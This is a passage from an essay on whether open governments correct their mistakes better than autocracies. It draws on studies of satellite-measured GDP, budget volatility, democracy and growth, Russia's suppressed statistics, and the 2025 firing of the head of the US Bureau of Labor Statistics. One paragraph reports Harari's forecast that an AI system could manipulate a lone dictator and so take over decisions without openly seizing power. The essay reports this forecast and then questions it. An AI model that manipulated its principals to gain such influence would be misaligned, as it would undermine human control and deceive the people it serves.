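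An invented example shows how the error could sustain itself. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two towns are angry about dirty water. In the first town, 300 of them say so online. In the second, officials have punished people for complaining, and only 30 do. Software that estimates public anger from online posts will rate the first town ten times angrier, so the government repairs its pipes. People in the second town conclude that complaining brings only trouble, and the next year only 20 of them post. The software had predicted few complaints there, so an official who checks its forecast against the new posts will think it accurate. Collecting more posts won't expose the mistake, because the same complaints will be missing from those too.

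Farrell and colleagues point out that when a hiring program in a democracy treats a racial group unfairly, members of that group can see the effect, protest and have some chance of getting the program changed. In a closed state, the people at the top may never learn that the bias exists.

Censorship affects what software learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained the same kind of language software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and freedom, and the difference carried over into programs built on them. Today's language models learn from far more text, and more varied text, so the effect on them could be weaker. The study also doesn't show that any official made a worse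 decision as a result.

The argument about distorted data is convincing for opinions, which people can hide, but much weaker for things a government can measure without asking anyone. A chemist could test the water in both towns and discover the mistake in an afternoon. However, the government would need a reason to send the chemist, and the software's output would have discouraged it from doing so.

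Harari also worries that a dictator might end up taking orders from the software. In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. It would not have to seize power openly, since a ruler who always picks from options that software has drawn up has already given away much of the decision. In *Nexus*, he adds that a government used to treating its leader as infallible may come to treat AI the same way, and so leave the AI's errors uncorrected.

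This is a forecast, and it assumes that dictators will trust software more than they trust their ministers. Those who have survived decades of palace politics may be slower to trust either. But even a faulty program with no plans of its own could do serious damage if the police used it to choose whom to detain and newspapers could not report the mistakes.

The clearest evidence that AI helps closed states concerns the control of unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of government contracts for facial recognition in China with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Such technology would have helped with one of the two shortages that brought down Bulgaria's government, because software that can pick a few organisers out of a crowd makes it easier to arrest only them.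 It does not supply the money to fix what people were protesting about. Fewer protests also give officials less information about local problems, so a problem such as dirty water may continue after the protests stop.

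## Comparisons across many countries

Either side can pick historical cases to fit its argument. Defenders of open criticism can cite China's famine, and sceptics can cite China's farm reforms or the American schools that kept a useless drug-education course. Figures covering nearly every country leave less room for such selection. But nobody keeps a list of every government's mistakes, so researchers have measured honest reporting of growth, steady budgets and economic growth, which ought to go with correcting mistakes.

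### Growth seen from space

Satellite measurements of night-time light can help reveal exaggerated growth figures, because a government can't easily make its country brighter at night. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares these measurements with official national income (GDP) in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Light and GDP usually rise together, but the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

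An economy that grows 2 per cent a year is 52 per cent larger after 21 years, while one that grows 2.7 per cent a year is 75 per cent larger. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022) that only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries of the period were democracies according to official figures, but ten were after correction.

Satellite measurements of night lights can be inaccurate too. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists the main faults: older sensors could not register differences between very bright places, light spills over into neighbouring areas, and satellites change over the years. These faults matter here only if they affect autocracies differently. Autocracies might also differ for innocent reasons, such as having more factories or connecting villages to the grid later. Martinez tested many such explanations,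 including weak statistical offices, and none accounted for the gap.

The best evidence that the exaggeration is deliberate is when and where the gap appears, because bad equipment or incompetence would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), found a wider gap in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among countries that started out poor, the gap appeared only after they had become too rich for cheap international loans and no longer gained from looking poor. It also appeared in investment and government spending, which governments measure themselves, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

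The satellite data are good evidence that closed governments misinform the public, but weaker evidence that they misinform themselves, because leaders may have better figures than they publish. Li Keqiang, a former Chinese premier, reportedly admitted that China's GDP figures were unreliable. But Soviet leaders had no accurate total for their own defence spending. The satellite data can't show which situation is more common.

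### Budgets that stay still and then jump

A government that notices problems early can respond gradually. Suppose two countries both need to spend more on flood defences. One raises its budget by 5 per cent a year for ten years. The other changes nothing for nine years, suffers a severe flood, and then raises its budget by 63 per cent in one go. Both end up with the same annual budget, but the second country's towns were poorly protected for most of the decade.

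Political scientists call this mixture of long calm and sudden change punctuated equilibrium, and they find it in every kind of government, because leaders can attend to only a few problems at a time. In *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) tested two opposite predictions about which governments show it most. An autocrat needs nobody's consent, so he might adjust spending more smoothly than a parliament. But he hears less about problems and can safely ignore those he does hear about until they threaten his rule, so he might wait longer and then change spending abruptly.

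The study used budgets from four countries that had each been freer at some times than at others, and measured how much each spending category changed from year to year relative to the whole budget. It summarised these changes with L-kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
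|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 (2004–06 and 2010–14) | 0.446 (1998–2003) |
| Turkey | 0.706 (1970–72 and 1979–2004) | 0.657 (1973–78) |
| Brazil | 0.354 (1972–85 and 1995–2001) | 0.321 (2002–10) |
| Malta | 0.652 (direct British rule, 1827–1921) | 0.569 (self-government, 1922–36) |

In all four countries the budget was less erratic in the freer period, and Malta's score fell further, to 0.499, after independence. Comparing each country with itself removes much of the effect of culture and geography. ELTE's *Publication* (2018), an abstract from a Hungarian university, reports that Hungarian budgets from 1868 to 2013 support the same prediction.

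The differences within each country are modest, though, and smaller than those between countries. Russia's budgets in its less free years, for example, were steadier than Turkey's in its free ones. Turkey's free period lasted only six years. Brazil's result reverses under ordinary kurtosis, an older measure that a few extreme values can dominate. Closed governments may also have hidden some of their spending, although Baumgartner and colleagues think these governments would hide the large, unpopular changes, in which case the true gap is wider.

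A steady budget is not necessarily a well-corrected one. A government can raise a useless programme's budget by 3 per cent every year, and a big change can be a correction, as when Congress voted in 1978 to phase out airline regulation after forty years. The budget studies provide some evidence about how long governments leave problems alone, but they don't measure whether the new spending worked.

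### Miracles and disasters

If correcting errors makes a country richer, open countries should grow faster, but for years economists disagreed about whether they did. There was much wider agreement that growth varies more in closed countries. Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018) confirmed this with data on 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789. Most growth miracles and most growth disasters have happened in autocracies. Taiwan and South Korea grew at more than 10 per cent a year in some periods under dictators, while Mobutu Sese Seko ruined Zaire's economy.

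One explanation is that more depends on the person in charge in an autocracy. Knutsen describes a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died in office of natural causes, chosen because the economy is unlikely to have caused such deaths. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with few limits on their power, but not after those of democratic leaders. This supports Popper's concern with limiting the damage that a bad ruler can do.

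Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, argue that democracy also raises average growth. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 away from it. They estimate that 25 years after a country became democratic, its income per head was about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

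The main difficulty for Acemoglu and colleagues was that countries tend to become democratic during a slump. Anyone who compares income just before and some years after may wrongly credit democracy with the recovery or blame it for the slump. They therefore allowed for each country's income over the previous four years. As a check, they also used the fact that democracy often spreads through a region in waves, so part of a country's move to democracy has little to do with its own economy. This gave an estimated gain in income of about 25 per cent. They found signs that democracies invested more, reformed their economies more, provided better schooling and health care and had less unrest, but they were less sure of these results.

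Other researchers have since questioned the 20 per cent. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, repeated the analysis with eight different ways of deciding which countries are autocracies. Autocracies did significantly worse on five of them. Blattman and colleagues then separated dictatorships in which one person or a small clique holds power from those run through a party or other institutions. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was as follows:

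- 2.4 per cent in democracies
- 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies
- 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies

Whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, one-person regimes accounted for the difference. This counts against the simplest version of Popper's argument, because institutionalised autocracies can censor their critics and still, on average, grow as fast as democracies. It also fits what happened in China, where the party learned far more after Mao than under him. But the measures of one-person rule barely agree, and the disadvantage of one-person rule was significant in only three of the seven combinations tested. Knutsen also found no evidence that autocracies with stronger legislatures grew faster, though the theory of checks and balances predicts they would.

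Two newer studies make a general growth advantage for democracy look doubtful, or at least dependent on the period and on which countries count as democratic. Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that democracy has reduced growth in this century, and blames a turn to populism and protectionism. The result also appears in night-time light, so false GDP figures can't explain it. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, extend the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to 2024 and estimate that a hybrid regime, which mixes democratic and autocratic features, lowers income per head by about 20 per cent.

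Recovery from disaster is a better test of correction than average growth. In *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, Imam and Temple (2023) classified five-year periods in the recent history of developing countries as growth, stagnation or collapse, and counted how often countries moved from one state to another. Collapses lasted longer under autocracy, and stagnation there was more likely to turn into collapse. They stress that these findings are descriptive and do not show causes. Wars or falling export prices could produce part of this pattern. Still, it is consistent with Amartya Sen's claim that democracies prevent famines even when they do little about ordinary hunger. In *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, Kunal Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016) similarly found that autocracies run by a party did better than democracies at speeding up growth but not at limiting the fall when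 growth slowed.

### Why countries are hard to compare

Campbell would have wanted random assignment, but constitutions cannot be randomly assigned to countries. Wealth, education and democracy tend to go together, so a rich democracy may correct its mistakes well because it can afford inspectors and statisticians, regardless of what its newspapers print. Following the same country over time helps with this problem, but whatever leads a country to change its form of government may also affect its economy.

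"Democracy" is also a rough measure of open criticism. Acemoglu and colleagues' measure mostly reflects competitive elections, limits on the executive and wide political participation, with less weight on civil liberties. All of these usually improve together after a country becomes democratic, so the study can't separate the effect of free criticism from the effect of voting. The study counted Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan as democracies in 2010, though Acemoglu and colleagues say both still struggled with corruption and weak government.

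A single score for a whole country also hides the differences inside it. Japan counted as a democracy when its nuclear regulator gave a whistleblower's name to the company he had accused. China counts as an autocracy, though farmers and local officials there corrected the commune system. Studies of whether American cities act on the results of their own trials come much closer to measuring correction, but they don't compare those cities with closed states.

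Economic growth is a poor measure of how well a state corrects its mistakes, because an oil discovery can hide years of bad policy and a war next door can wipe out the gains from good policy. There is fairly good statistical evidence that closed states have more extreme outcomes and publish less accurate figures. The evidence that open states correct ordinary mistakes faster is much weaker.

### Russia's missing figures

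A country's score can also change quickly, and official statistics are among the first things to be restricted. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its government stopped publishing much of its data. The customs service suspended its detailed trade figures that April, saying it wanted to avoid incorrect estimates and speculation. To protect commercial banks from sanctions, the central bank let them withhold their accounts. The government ended publication of oil production figures in 2023, and in 2025 the statistics office stopped publishing monthly births and deaths.

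The sanctions argument has some merit, since a country at war has good reason not to tell its enemies which banks handle which payments. But it doesn't explain why birth figures should be secret. Births were falling and the war was killing large numbers of young men, so those figures would have embarrassed the government.

Outsiders have reconstructed some of the missing data. Trade figures were the easiest, because China, India and Turkey publish their trade with Russia. The Russian news site Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service have counted dead soldiers by name from obituaries, cemeteries and official notices, and their count passed 100,000 in 2025. This is a minimum, because many deaths leave no public trace. The journalists can publish the count only because they work beyond the reach of the Russian police, and the government blocks their sites inside Russia. The Soviet Union similarly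 hid its infant deaths, and foreigners assumed the worst.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without giving evidence, that someone had rigged the numbers to make him look bad. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett pointed to the size of the revisions.

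The revisions were unusually large, and it was reasonable to ask why. The bureau revises every monthly estimate because many employers answer its survey late. The commissioner doesn't collect the answers or calculate the totals, and sees the figures only after career staff have finished them. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

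The bureau's staff showed no sign of flattering the president in their next reports. In September they revised the June figure again, from a small gain to a loss of 13,000 jobs. A few days later, after their yearly check of the surveys against tax records, they announced that employers had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than the monthly surveys had suggested. The White House took this as proof that the bureau was failing. But most of the error fell in Joe Biden's presidency, and the correction came out under his Republican successor, so a bureau trying to help the Democrats would have had little reason to announce it.

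The Senate, which must approve the president's choice of commissioner, also still acted as a check. At the end of September the White House withdrew its first nominee, E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, after some Republican senators showed little enthusiasm for him. Some figures were missing that autumn, including October's unemployment rate and consumer price index, but that was because a government shutdown had stopped the bureau from collecting the data.

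Dismissing a commissioner can do harm even if no one changes the figures. The next commissioner and the staff know what happened, and may be less willing to announce an awkward revision promptly. Investors and voters may also stop believing accurate figures.
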